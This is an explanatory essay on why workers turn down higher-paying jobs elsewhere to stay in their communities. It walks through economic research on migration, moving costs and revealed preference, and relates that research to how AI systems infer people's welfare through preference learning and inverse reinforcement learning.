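# What AI systems should learn about welfare from people who refuse higher pay to stay in their communities

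## Workers who stay and systems that learn from choices

Many people stay in regions where pay is low even when employers elsewhere offer more. Economists have argued about the reasons since at least the 1960s, because the pay these workers give up is easy to measure but what they stay for doesn't appear in wage records. Their behaviour now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers build systems that estimate what people want from what they choose, and a refusal to move could reflect several quite different preferences.

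Take an invented case. A machinist in a declining town earns $50,000 a year. Her mother lives nearby, and she owns a house. Over six years, employers in another city offer her three jobs at $62,000, and she turns down all three. The raise would have been 24%. Had she taken an offer at the very start of the six years, she would by now have earned up to $72,000 more, before tax and before any difference in rent. She is a stayer, meaning a person who remains in a region although jobs elsewhere appear to pay more. ("Appear", because a higher wage in a dearer city may buy no more than a lower wage at home.)

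An observer who knows only this cannot tell why she refused. She may love the town, or she may be staying only because her mother needs her. She may have no idea what a house in the city costs, or she may know exactly and also know that her own would not sell for enough to buy one. She may also be making a mistake by putting off a move that she would be glad to have made. Because all of these explanations predict the same three refusals, the observer needs another fact to tell them apart, such as what she did after someone agreed to buy the house.

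### How common staying is

Few Americans move to another state in any given year. Ransom (2026), in *New Developments in Understanding Why People Do Not Move*, puts the share at about 3%, and recent counts are lower. The Census Bureau (2025), in *States with High Numbers of In-Movers From Other States...*, counted just over 7.5 million people who had changed state within the year, or 2.3% of the population. The figure for 2024 was 2.1%, according to USAFacts' *What states are people moving to and from?*, which uses the same official survey. About one in eight Americans had moved to a new home in 2023, but fewer than a fifth of those movers had crossed a state line.

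The gaps between places are large enough to make this puzzling. Ransom calculates that output per person in 2023 was over $26,000 higher in the US county at the 75th percentile than in the county at the 25th. But output is not the same as pay, and most people who stay never had a firm offer from anywhere else, so a low migration rate is weak evidence of refusals like the machinist's.

Half of all adults born in the United States live within 50 miles of their birthplace, and about a quarter live within ten, according to census records matched to Social Security files in Zabek's *Local Ties in Spatial Equilibrium* (2019). People born locally make up an especially large share of the population in depressed places. In a later presentation of the same work, Zabek (2021) put the locally born share of residents in 2000 at 70% in Dayton, Ohio, 40% in Dallas, Texas, and 18% in Washington, DC. These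 shares are rough because Zabek's working paper counts as local anyone who lives in the state of their birth, which probably understates ties in the small states of the East. The understatement must be close to its worst in Washington, which has suburbs in Maryland and Virginia.

Dayton's history suggests that a high share of natives, such as its 70%, reflects few people moving in at least as much as residents' reluctance to leave. In 1970 the Dayton and Dallas areas had similar populations, and in each about two thirds of residents came from within the state. Dayton's share has changed little since then, while Dallas's fell because outsiders moved in. An observer who treated the share as a direct measure of attachment to home would therefore overestimate how much Dayton's residents differ from other people.

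The share of workers born in the state still helps predict what happens when work disappears. Zabek compared how the growth of Chinese imports in the 1990s and early 2000s, which hurt local employers, affected areas where this share was above 60% and areas where it was lower. For each additional $1,000 of import competition per worker, the areas with fewer locals lost about 0.8% of their population relative to other places. Population hardly responded in the areas with more locals, but wages fell by about 0.6% and the share of people working or looking for work dropped by 0.8 percentage points.

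### After the rise of Chinese imports

The closest real counterpart to the machinist's town is the American factory town after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 through state payroll records kept for unemployment insurance, linked to data on age, schooling, ethnicity and country of birth. They measured how much each commuting zone, a cluster of counties in which most people both live and work, was exposed to growing imports from China by its mix of industries in 2000. They used China's exports to eight other rich countries to separate the import growth that came from the Chinese side from swings in American demand. Their results compare more exposed zones with less exposed ones, so they cannot show the trade's effect on the country as a whole.

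The figures below are for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. Unless otherwise noted, they are in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000. By 2019 such a zone had lost a further 1.4 points of manufacturing employment, or about one factory worker in seven.

Workers in this position became less likely to leave for better labour markets, contrary to what economists had long assumed. Within two years, moves to jobs in other zones had fallen by 0.4 to 0.6 points, and they were still 0.29 points down in 2019. Arrivals from other zones fell by more, 0.58 points, so the exposed zones had a net loss of workers to the rest of the country. The fall in departures was concentrated among white workers, workers without a college degree and workers in the lowest-paid third of jobs, while graduates and Hispanic workers moved more than before.

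Autor and colleagues list three possible explanations for the fall in departures. People may stay because they lack money or have ties to family and friends. Government transfers may go further in a town where imports have lowered the cost of living. Or the places where these workers would naturally have moved may have been hurt by the same imports. Their data cannot distinguish among the three. A fixed love of home can explain why few people leave, but it seems safe to infer that it cannot by itself explain why fewer leave after the local factories shrink. Something else must have changed, whether people's savings, the value of their houses, their prospects elsewhere, or how much their relatives needed them.

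Jobs did come back outside manufacturing, where employment grew slowly until 2010 and then quickly. By 2019 it had risen by 3.5 points, mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and total employment was 2.1 points higher than it would have been in a zone of average exposure. But the new jobs went mostly to young adults who had been under 18 in 2000 and to foreign-born adults taking their first recorded job in the United States, rather than to the people who had lost the old ones. Women accounted for about three quarters of the net gain, and 62% of it was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Because population grew faster than employment, the share of working-age people with a job was still about one point lower in 2019, although by then the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

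Results were more mixed for workers who already had a factory job in 2000. The share of them with a job fell by nearly a percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019. Autor and colleagues also write of "permanent falls in employment" for these workers, a stronger claim than their 2019 estimates support. The lasting damage is easier to see in the kind of work they did. They were 1.6 points less likely to hold a job in another zone and 2.5 points more likely to work outside manufacturing in the same one. Fewer of them moved up into the best-paid third of jobs, and those who had started in high-paying industries tended to move into low-paying ones.

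The town's employment figures are therefore a poor guide to the machinist's welfare, because total employment can recover fully while she ends up stocking shelves. Payroll records are also incomplete, since they list the jobs people took but not the offers they turned down. Her case is invented partly to fill that gap, with three definite refusals and a known amount of forgone pay.

### Learning what people want from what they do

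Preference learning means estimating what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on the estimate. Chatbot makers use it when they ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A job site does something simpler when it records which listings a user opens and reorders the rest.

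Much of this reasoning is older than AI. Economists use the term revealed preference for the inference that a person prefers what they chose to what they could have chosen instead. The inference works only if the alternative was available. If no bank would lend the machinist a deposit, she could not have taken the city job, and her refusal is very weak evidence of how she feels about the town. Stated preference is what people say they would choose in a described situation. Ransom summarises one such survey, in which Koşar and colleagues gave people randomised hypothetical scenarios and asked how likely they would be to move in each. Researchers using this method can stipulate that the job is certain and the information complete, which is rarely true in real life, but the answers have no consequences for the respondents.

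Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole patterns of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number, and the system learns by trial and error to get a high total. The inverse method starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

A reward function that counts only dollars predicts that the machinist leaves at the first offer, so it can't explain her refusals unless she believes the city job will vanish within months. Adding a bonus of more than $12,000 a year for living in the town explains them. The same bonus for living near her mother, wherever her mother lives, explains them equally well, as does a single large penalty for moving. More refusals of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but a change of circumstances might. If her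 mother moved to the city, the town bonus would predict a fourth refusal, while the mother bonus would predict that she takes the job.

### Two systems and four views of welfare

Two AI systems with the same evidence about the machinist could push her life in opposite directions. Suppose developers trained one on people's choices, and the other has instructions to raise its users' incomes. The first would soon stop showing her jobs outside the town, since she never takes them, and would treat her as someone who already has what she wants. The second would count the $12,000 as a loss every year she stays and treat her refusals as an obstacle, so it would keep sending the offers, perhaps with a reminder of the pay she has forgone and a link to a relocation grant.

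Either system could do harm. If she stayed because the house would not sell, the system trained on choices would not show her the jobs she wants. If she stayed to look after her mother, the income system would keep recommending for years that she move, though she has good reason to stay. A state agency that used such systems to plan for a whole region would face the same choice, with more money at stake, between creating work in the town and helping people leave.

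The two designs rest on different ideas of what makes a person well off. On the income view, welfare is income or what it buys, so the machinist is worse off by whatever the $12,000 would have bought after rent. On the revealed-preference view, her choice is the best evidence of what is good for her, and it shows that staying is worth at least as much to her as the pay she refused. On the well-being view, how good the choice was for her depends on her happiness, life satisfaction and mental health afterward. On the reasons view, it matters why she stayed, and a duty to her mother, a sense of who she is and a resignation learned in hard times get different weights.

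The four accounts agree in easy cases. If the city job paid more, and she wanted it, would thrive in it and had no reason to refuse it, nobody would tell her to stay. The accounts disagree when one of those conditions fails. Suppose she never learned what the city job would buy. Does her refusal still count as her preference? If she knew everything relevant and would choose to stay again, but would have been happier in the city within a year, was staying a mistake? If she is miserable but stays for her mother's sake, should her mother's good count too, and can a sacrifice be the right choice without being good for the person who makes it? If she wants little because the town has offered little for twenty years, it is unclear how far a system that aims at her welfare should defer to what she wants.

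## The income view, and how much income stayers give up

Much of the appeal of the income view, which counts the machinist's refusals as a loss, is practical. Employers report pay in dollars for nearly everyone they hire, so an AI system can compare a machinist in one state with a nurse in another without surveying either of them. Happiness ratings are harder to compare, because two people who both answer "7 out of 10" may not feel the same.

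People can also use money for almost any purpose. An agency can help a worker earn more without knowing whether she wants a bigger house, college for her children or an early retirement, and without judging which is best for her. Income is also linked to other things nearly everyone values. People with higher incomes live longer on average, and their children tend to stay in school longer and earn more as adults. Money doesn't explain all of this, since illness also lowers earnings and well-paid parents give their children advantages besides money. But there is a strong case for a measure that tracks health and children's prospects even loosely when the alternative is guessing what somebody wants.

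Another argument is that staying lowers national output. Suppose a machinist makes parts worth $80,000 a year in her town and would make $95,000 worth in a city with newer machines and closer suppliers (both figures are invented). If she stays, the country produces $15,000 less each year, and if millions of people stay in places like hers, the loss is large. In Zabek's model, where workers differ in how much they prefer their birthplace, migration to productive places raises national productivity and also raises wages in other places. In the same model, wage subsidies in depressed towns reduce national output only slightly, because they induce few people to change where they live.

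The output argument works only if the city makes workers more productive, rather than merely attracting productive workers. It bears on the machinist's own welfare only if she receives the gain. If her rent rises by as much as her pay, she still produces more, but the gain goes to her landlord.

### The income view in simulated economies

AI researchers who simulate economies have mostly adopted the income view, with a deduction for effort. A well-known early example comes from the software company Salesforce, where Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained two kinds of agent by reinforcement learning. Four simulated workers gathered wood and stone on a small map, traded them, and built houses in return for coins. A simulated government set the tax rates and shared out the revenue equally. Each worker learned to maximise

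u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − l

where c is the number of coins the worker holds, l is the total labour it has done, and η is a positive number that sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. As η approaches 1, the first term becomes the logarithm of c, and a 24% raise then adds the same utility for a worker with 100 coins as for one with 10,000. The government's reward was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of everyone's coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same.

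Walking across the map counts as labour in this simulation, but living in one part of it rather than another has no value in itself, so a worker who stayed on poor ground because it was home would end up with less utility. Zheng and colleagues were studying taxes rather than attachment to place, and they point out that their simulated government could pursue any other measure of social welfare. On the measure they chose, the learned taxes did 16% better than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Discussing a later version of the work in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) cautions that a different welfare function could rank the tax schedules differently.

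Newer simulators are far larger but use almost the same definition of a good life. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards up to 10,000 simulated households for consuming more and working less, and rewards the tax authority for growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy), equality and welfare. In one simulation, raising the retirement age increased GDP and consumption but reduced welfare and utility per person.

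*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to play up to a hundred workers with written life stories. The standard utility function is again after-tax income less a cost of labour. A second version also subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the model reports that the worker it is playing is dissatisfied. In principle, that penalty could reflect something like a love of home. In the paper's example, though, the worker is an entrepreneur who is satisfied because taxes leave 68 cents of the next dollar earned.

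The most recent of these projects shows how far output and welfare can diverge even when people care only about consumption and leisure. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, fitted simulated households to American spending surveys and let a language model try tax policies on them before choosing one. They compared its choices with those the same model made without the simulator. When the goal was GDP, the model chose lower taxes with the simulator, and by 2025 simulated GDP was 8.9% higher and hours worked were 13.3% higher. When the goal was total welfare, it chose higher and more progressive taxes, and in the final year welfare was 34% higher, while GDP was 11% lower and hours were 12% lower. The distribution of consumption among the simulated households overlaps 95% with that of real ones, but this match can't show that real households care only about consumption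 and leisure.

Economists who write about the effects of AI often simplify by treating income as the only measure of workers' welfare. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax on workers whose skills complement AI, with the proceeds going to workers whom AI can replace. In the model, the tax is a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses, if it keeps the replaceable workers' wages at their starting level. By that test, a machinist who had to leave her town to find work would be no worse off if she still took home $50,000.

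None of these utility functions has a term for where a person lives or who lives nearby. That omission is reasonable in a study of taxes, but it would matter a great deal if a developer reused such a function in a system that advises people about jobs.

### Who earns the higher wages

Even if income is all that matters, stayers don't necessarily give up much of it. Comparing average pay in two places may overstate their sacrifice. Wages in the areas around San Francisco, San Jose and Washington are roughly 35% above the national average, and in Brownsville and Laredo, Texas, they are about 26% below it. But the people who work in San Francisco might well out-earn the people of Laredo wherever they lived. Part of the reason is selection, which means that people who move already differ from people who stay before anyone moves.

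Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023), in *Location, Location, Location*, separated what workers bring to a place from what the place adds. They used quarterly payroll records from 2010 to mid-2018 for workers aged 22 to 62 in all 741 American commuting zones. The records cover about 95% of private-sector jobs, along with state and local government. The core of their method is an equation for each worker's earnings in each quarter:

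log earnings = worker effect + workplace effect + age and time effects + error

The worker effect is whatever a person carries from job to job, including skills that no survey records. The workplace effect is what an employer pays above or below the usual rate to anyone it hires. Researchers can separate the two by following people who change employers. If the same people earn 10% more whenever they go from one workplace to another, and 10% less when they go back, the difference comes from the workplaces. Card and colleagues then averaged the workplace effects in each zone to get that zone's premium. The difference between two zones' premiums is the change in pay that a randomly chosen worker could expect from swapping a typical job in one for a typical job in the other.

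Only about half of the variation in average earnings between zones came from the places, and the rest came from differences between the workers. Good data on schooling and experience would have missed much of the workers' half, because in survey data some 150 worker characteristics and detailed industry information together explain only about 30% of the variation in wages between zones. An AI system that adjusted for everything on a worker's CV would therefore still tend to overestimate what she could earn by moving. The claim about lost output is also weaker, because if half of the pay gap comes from the workers themselves, moving people from low-wage to high-wage places adds much less to national output than the raw gap suggests.

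The earnings of people who moved give some support to this division. Their earnings were steady before the move, then rose on arrival if they had gone from a low-paying zone to a high-paying one, and fell if they had gone the other way. But the method assumes that an employer pays the same premium to everyone it hires, so it is less reliable for a worker whose skills suit one city unusually well.

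Movers also tend to gain less than the difference in premiums. Those who go to a better-paying zone typically leave an employer that pays well by local standards and join one that pays poorly by the new zone's standards. For every 10% difference in premium between the zones, joining a lower-ranked employer costs them nearly 4% in pay. A worker who already has one of the best jobs in a poor town may therefore gain little in pay by leaving.

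### What the city costs

Pay is higher in bigger cities, but so are prices. Card and colleagues estimate that workers with at least some college education earn about 26% more in a commuting zone with ten times as many people, but that the place itself raises their pay by only about 10%. Workers with no more than a high school education earn about 9% more in the larger zone, and the place itself raises their pay by about 5%.

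Rebecca Diamond and Enrico Moretti used detailed data on spending and prices to work out what people with different incomes and levels of education can buy in each commuting zone. Card and colleagues use an estimate from that research, which implies that living costs are about 10% higher for both groups of workers in a zone ten times the size. These higher costs cancel the gain for college-educated workers and leave workers without any college 4% to 5% worse off.

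Card and colleagues' housing figures suggest that moving is an even worse bargain. They find that housing costs rise by at least 2% for each 10% increase in a zone's size. Because housing takes at least a third of a typical household's budget, pay would have to rise by about 17% in the larger zone just to keep up. In the published version, *Location, Location, Location* (2025), Card, Rothstein and Yi conclude that workers who move to higher-wage zones can consume no more than before, and perhaps less. These are averages over hundreds of places, so a particular town and city could easily differ. But they are strong evidence against treating a gap in average wages as the income stayers give up.

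Moving to a city may once have raised pay more for people like the machinist. David Autor argued in 2019 that the extra pay cities offer to workers without degrees had been falling for decades, as the mid-level factory and office jobs that used to draw them there disappeared. Card and colleagues' records begin too late to test this, but they show how small the extra pay was by the 2010s. Zones rank nearly the same by pay for better-educated and less-educated workers, but where a zone's overall premium is 10% higher, workers with some college gain about 11% and workers without any gain about 7%. If Autor is right, an AI system that used earlier generations' careers to estimate the gains from moving to a city would overestimate them for a machinist today.

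### The machinist's $12,000

The machinist differs from these averages in having firm offers, which helps the income view. Suppose an observer knew only that machinists average $50,000 in her town and $62,000 in the city. Following Card and colleagues, the observer should attribute about half of the gap to differences between the workers and expect her to earn about $56,000 in the city. But an employer who has looked at her record and offered her $62,000 has already taken her skills into account, so the correction for selection no longer applies.

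Prices matter in both cases. The table shows how much more or less she could buy each year after moving, in pre-tax dollars at her home town's prices. The figures are illustrative.

| Living costs in the city | With a firm offer of $62,000 | With expected pay of $56,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at home | +$12,000 | +$6,000 |
| 10% higher | +$6,400 | +$900 |
| 20% higher | +$1,700 | −$3,300 |
| 30% higher | −$2,300 | −$6,900 |

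Her house could matter more than average prices. Suppose everything else costs the same in the city, but a house like hers costs $150,000 more than hers would sell for, and she has to borrow the difference at 6%. The interest is $9,000 a year. If taxes take a quarter of her $12,000 raise, the interest uses up the remaining $9,000, and she still has to pay for the move and any trips home.

On those figures, even a model built on the income view would favour staying if it included housing. A system that compared only the two salaries would spend six years urging her to take a job that left her no richer. Including housing also limits what her refusals can reveal about her attachment to the town. If the real gain is $1,700, then any reason worth $1,700 a year is enough to explain them. If an observer valued her attachment at $12,000, most of that figure would reflect the city's rents.

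Some stayers do give up a lot of income, most clearly those with no job at home and a real prospect of one elsewhere. Card and colleagues left out any quarter in which a worker earned less than $3,800, roughly what a full-time job pays at the federal minimum wage, so they don't measure how much someone without a job would gain by moving to one. The gain from moving also stays large for people who can avoid the city's housing costs, perhaps by living with a cousin, and for those with an offer from an employer that pays well even by the city's standards.

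Depressed towns could be another exception, because in Zabek's model real wages there stay lower when few people leave. This is compatible with Card and colleagues' finding because they describe high-wage and low-wage zones in general, and a particular town that has lost its factories may have low pay without rents low enough to make up for it. The income stayers give up also depends on age. Card and colleagues find that early experience in a big city raises later pay only modestly, but some studies of people whom events forced to move, covered in a later section, suggest much larger gains for the young.

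### What income leaves out

Adjusting for prices makes the income view more accurate but also exposes a gap. If people who move to high-wage cities can't buy more there, income doesn't explain why they move. Card and colleagues note that, in the standard economic model, this pattern means that productive places also have attractions, which residents pay for through higher living costs. People also pay more to live somewhere with a short commute, a quiet street or a good school district, and the machinist may be giving up higher wages for evenings with her mother. A measure of welfare that leaves out what people knowingly give up money for will count many of these choices as losses.

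A defender of the income view could accept this and add the missing terms. Researchers already subtract a cost for hours worked, and they could add a term for living near home to the same equations, though someone would have to assign it a value.

The better defence is that income widens people's choices, even if it isn't what they ultimately want. With another $12,000 a year, the machinist could pay for a carer, fly home every month, or save until she could afford to come back for good. Helping her earn more is therefore a reasonable default for an AI system that doesn't know what she wants.

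This defence works well for money that comes without conditions. If her present employer raised her pay by $12,000, she could do everything she does now and more. A raise that depends on moving gives her some options and takes away others. In the city she could hire a carer, but she could no longer look in on her mother after work herself. Whether that leaves her with more choice or less depends on how much she values each option, which the system's designer hoped to avoid asking. So the argument from choice is a good reason to help workers like her get such offers and to make sure they can afford to accept, but a much weaker reason to count it as a loss when a worker who could afford to accept says no.

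## The revealed-preference view: staying shows what home is worth

On the revealed-preference view, the machinist's refusals didn't make her worse off, because she preferred the life she kept. An observer who counts them as a loss has left something out.

The best argument for this view is that she knows far more about her life than an observer does. She knows how fast her mother's health is failing, which neighbours would help in an emergency, and how lonely she was the last time she lived away. Nobody has written most of this down, and she might struggle to list it. An economist or an AI system sees only her pay, her age and perhaps the value of her house. Unlike an adviser, she also bears the cost of a mistake, which is $12,000 a year if she is wrong to stay.

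People can hold this view and still accept that some people choose badly, as long as they think outsiders would choose worse. That is plausible when outsiders have mostly wage data, because they will then consistently undervalue staying and recommend too many moves. Under this view, outsiders also don't have to decide which reasons for staying are good. If a man gives up as much pay to stay with his bowling team as a woman does to stay near her mother, their reasons count equally.

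Preferences estimated from choices can also help predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the rate. Gillingham and colleagues used the cars Danes bought and sold under that tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and reduce emissions. An analyst could use the same method to estimate what workers would gain from a relocation grant before anyone paid for it.

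A single refusal supports only a modest claim, however. If the machinist knew the terms and could have accepted, her refusal puts a lower bound on the worth of what she kept. The bound is the real gain she gave up, after allowing for the city's prices. And there is no upper bound. Staying might be worth $13,000 a year to her or $200,000, and she would have refused in either case. Only an acceptance could narrow the range. If prices were the same in both places and she turned down $62,000 but took $70,000, staying was worth between $12,000 and $20,000 a year to her. (The examples below also assume equal prices unless they mention housing costs.)

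### Pay gaps as the price of a place

A compensating differential is extra pay that makes up for a drawback, or lower pay that people accept in return for an advantage. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that disagreeable trades tend to pay more, as night shifts do today. Around 1980 the economists Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback applied the idea to places, and most later work on wages and the quality of life in cities builds on their model.

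In its simplest form, all workers have the same tastes and can move at no cost. If one town offered a better life than the rest, people would move there, and the newcomers would push rents up and wages down until the advantage was gone. In the resulting equilibrium nobody can gain by moving, so differences in pay and rent must exactly offset differences in what the places are like to live in. For two places this gives

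worth of a place's attractions = extra housing cost − extra pay

Suppose a worker in the machinist's town earns $12,000 less than she would in the city and pays $7,000 less for housing. The town's attractions must be worth $5,000 a year to her, or everybody would leave. Roback's model also includes employers, who can afford high wages and rents only where something makes them more productive. Card and colleagues' remark about the attractions of productive places rests on this model.

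Both simplifications matter for stayers. When tastes differ, the $5,000 is what the town is worth to the marginal resident, someone who would leave if the pay gap grew slightly. A woman with family in the town may value it at many times that amount, and the market price would not show it. Zabek's model drops this first simplification and lets tastes differ. The assumption of free movement is harder to defend. If moving is expensive, or people don't know what other places offer, a pay gap can last for decades even if the lower-paid town has no special attraction. Economists who wanted to measure attachment therefore turned from market prices to individual choices.

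### From refusals to a number

The usual tool is the random utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It gives each option a systematic value that the observer can model plus a part that the observer can't see:

utility of a place = b × pay + worth of the place + random part

Here b is the wage sensitivity, the utility a worker gets from each extra $1,000 of annual pay. The random part covers whatever else affects her choice at this moment, such as a new boyfriend in the city or a quarrel with a foreman. It need not be random to her, since she knows all three terms and picks the place with the higher total. The observer can only predict how likely she is to pick each place.

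To calculate that probability, the observer has to assume how the random parts vary. The most convenient assumption is that they are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The mathematics then reduces to the logit formula:

P(stay) = exp(V_home) / (exp(V_home) + exp(V_city))

where V is the systematic part of each utility. Dividing the probability of staying by the probability of leaving and taking the logarithm gives a simpler version:

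log odds of staying = h − b × raise

where h is the worth of staying apart from pay.

Now suppose employers offer a $12,000 raise to a large number of workers in the machinist's position, and 3% accept. The odds of staying are 97 to 3, and the logarithm of that ratio is 3.48. If wage sensitivity is 0.1 per $1,000, the raise is worth 1.2 units of utility. Staying must therefore be worth 3.48 + 1.2 = 4.68 units, or about $46,800 a year. The same numbers predict how many would accept other raises:

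| Raise offered | Share who accept |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| $12,000 | 3% |
| $24,000 | 9% |
| $46,800 | 50% |
| $60,000 | 79% |

The $46,800 is the raise at which half of these workers would leave, but the raise they turned down in this example was only $12,000. The remaining $34,800 is the log odds divided by the wage sensitivity, and it depends on the assumed shape of the random part.

The estimate depends just as heavily on the wage sensitivity, which the observer needs at least two different raises to work out. If 3% of workers accept $12,000 and 9% accept $24,000, the log odds of staying fall by about 1.2 for the extra $12,000, or about 0.1 per $1,000. With the same 3% acceptance rate, a sensitivity of 0.05 would imply that staying is worth $81,600, and a sensitivity of 0.2 would imply $29,400. Economists have not settled on a value for real migration. The calculation also assumes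 that all the workers who stayed had heard of the offer and could have taken it. A later section covers cases where this is false.

### Choosing with the future in mind

The one-period model treats a raise as lasting a year, but a worker who moves may earn more for the rest of her career. If the machinist expects to stay for 20 years in whichever place she chooses, and discounts future money at 5% a year, the $12,000 raise is worth about $150,000 today. A one-time cost of moving could explain her refusal on its own only if it were larger than that.

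Dynamic discrete choice models extend the logit formula to decisions of this kind. Each year a person in some situation s (her town, her pay, her age) takes an action a, such as staying or moving to a particular city. The value of the action, Q, is this year's reward r plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × expected V(s′)

Here s′ is next year's situation and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of being in a situation is

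V(s) = σ × log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/σ) over all actions

where σ measures how large the random parts are. This is the average utility of the best available action, allowing for the fact that next year's random parts may favour any of them. A person with more options therefore has a higher V even if she never uses them. The probability of each action again follows the logit formula, with Q/σ in place of V_home and V_city.

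*The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions* (Kennan and Walker, 2011) uses a model of this kind to study moves between American states. Its data cover white men with a high-school education, drawn from a national survey that has followed a group of young people since 1979. In the model, a man decides each year where to live, knowing that he can move again later. The model accounts for his age, his birthplace, his current wage, and where he lived and what he earned the year before. It also allows for some men who never consider moving.

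Kennan and Walker concluded that income prospects have a substantial influence on migration. Men tended to move to states with higher average wages, and they also tended to leave when their own earnings had turned out badly where they were. But most of them never moved, although many states offered more. To reproduce that, the model needs a large cost of moving, which Kennan and Walker put at about $312,000 for the average mover, in 2010 dollars, "if the payoff shocks are ignored". (Payoff shocks are the random parts of utility.)

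Because of that condition, the $312,000 is roughly the cost a man would face if someone made him move in a year when he had no particular reason to go. Men who move have usually had a strong reason that year, such as, in Ransom's example, a partner taking a job in a distant city. When the random parts are included in the cost, the average cost of the moves people make is negative. So the figure doesn't mean that movers bear a cost of $312,000, let alone spend that much on removal vans and deposits. It is also less extravagant than it looks, since it comes to about $25,000 a year when spread over 20 years at 5%.

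The estimated moving cost doesn't measure the worth of home either. Ransom describes it as the total subjective value of staying put, but Kennan and Walker count attachment to a man's home state separately, and the moving cost is added to it. In a model of this kind, the cost comes from moving itself, so a man who left Ohio for Texas would face another large cost to leave Texas the following year, even if he disliked it there. As Ransom points out, such models imply that a one-time subsidy could persuade people to move, after which high moving costs would keep them in the new place. Someone who had stayed in Ohio out of love for it would be more likely to go back. In *The Dynamics of Internal Migration*, Howard and Shao (2026) replace most of the moving cost with lasting preferences for particular places, and a later section covers the evidence for them.

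### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of the average moving cost range from about two to ten times annual income, according to Ransom. *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models* (Howard, 2024) shows that much of this variation comes from researchers' choices. A range that wide would be hard to explain if the estimates measured how much people value staying, since many of the studies cover the same country and similar periods.

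Howard's argument is mostly algebra. In the standard model, wages enter utility as logarithms, and the random parts are independent and start afresh in every period and for every place. If the population is also in a steady state, with as many people arriving in each place as leaving it, the gains and losses from moving cancel out across the whole population. What remains is

average moving cost = (log odds of not moving + uncertainty about where movers go) / wage sensitivity

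averaged over the people who move. The uncertainty is Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory of how hard it is to guess an outcome. It is zero if all movers go to the same place, and it equals the logarithm of 20 if they are equally likely to go to any of 20 places.

In the machinists' example, with one city to move to, the log odds of 3.48 gave $34,800, and adding the refused $12,000 raise gave $46,800. Suppose instead that the workers can choose among 20 equally attractive cities, all paying $12,000 more, and that 3% still leave, spread evenly among them. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, which adds about $30,000 and raises the estimated worth of staying to about $76,700, even though the workers' behaviour hasn't changed. The estimate rises because workers in a 20-city model have 20 chances each year of a large random reason to leave, so staying must be worth more to them if 97%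 still stay.

Howard applied the formula to American census and survey data from 2000. Wage sensitivity was set at 1 for convenience, so the comparisons between rows mean more than the dollar amounts:

| How the researcher sets up the model | Share who moved | Average moving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between states over one year | 2.4% | $315,000 |
| Moves between states over five years | 8.5% | $262,000 |
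| The same, with each person's birthplace known | 8.5% | $234,000 |
| Moves between smaller areas over five years | 17.3% | $281,000 |

The first row is within $3,000 of Kennan and Walker's estimate. Howard calls this a coincidence because their model is much richer and uses dollars of a different year, but it is striking that a formula containing little more than migration rates gives the same order of magnitude. The estimated moving cost also depends on how a researcher divides the country, even though the division doesn't change how hard it is to move. In a deliberately absurd example, if a researcher treated every house in America as a separate place, the average moving cost would be at least 7.2 units. If the researcher divided the country into odd-numbered and even-numbered houses instead, it would be about 1.3.

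The estimated cost of leaving depends on the length of the period, which could cause trouble for an AI system that watches people continuously. If 3% of workers leave in a year, the log odds of staying are 3.48 for the year but about 9.4 for any single day. A job site that treated each day as a new decision, with the same wage sensitivity, would raise the estimate from $34,800 to about $94,000. Howard notes that the estimate grows without limit as the periods get shorter.

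Adding information about people, by contrast, lowers the estimated cost of moving. Knowing someone's birthplace makes it easier to predict where she will live, so the estimate falls even though nothing in her life has changed. Among the studies Howard compares, models that include people's wealth, job offers or limited knowledge of other places tend to produce lower moving costs. In Charly Porcher's model of Brazil, for instance, moving costs are 40% higher when the model leaves out the difficulty of learning about other regions. Howard concludes that the average moving cost measures "the size of a black box", meaning how little information the model contains about where people will live next.

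This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a model to measure what home is worth, but the models can still be useful. Howard finds that the arbitrary choices mostly don't affect predictions of how a regional shock or a policy would change migration. The main exception is a policy that cuts moving costs by some percentage, because the size of the cut depends on the size of the estimate. A planner can reasonably use such a model to predict how many people would leave a town if wages there fell, while ignoring its estimate of their moving costs.

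Survey experiments avoid some of these difficulties by fixing the alternatives in advance. In Koşar and colleagues' survey of hypothetical moves, respondents would pay an average of $54,000 to avoid moving, less than a fifth of Kennan and Walker's figure. Ransom, who co-wrote the survey study, reasonably takes the gap as a sign that the earlier estimates include things other than willingness to pay.

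### The same model in machine learning

AI researchers started from a different problem and arrived at almost the same equations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, partly because developers often can't write down a good reward function for a task. Early methods had trouble with noisy or imperfect behaviour.

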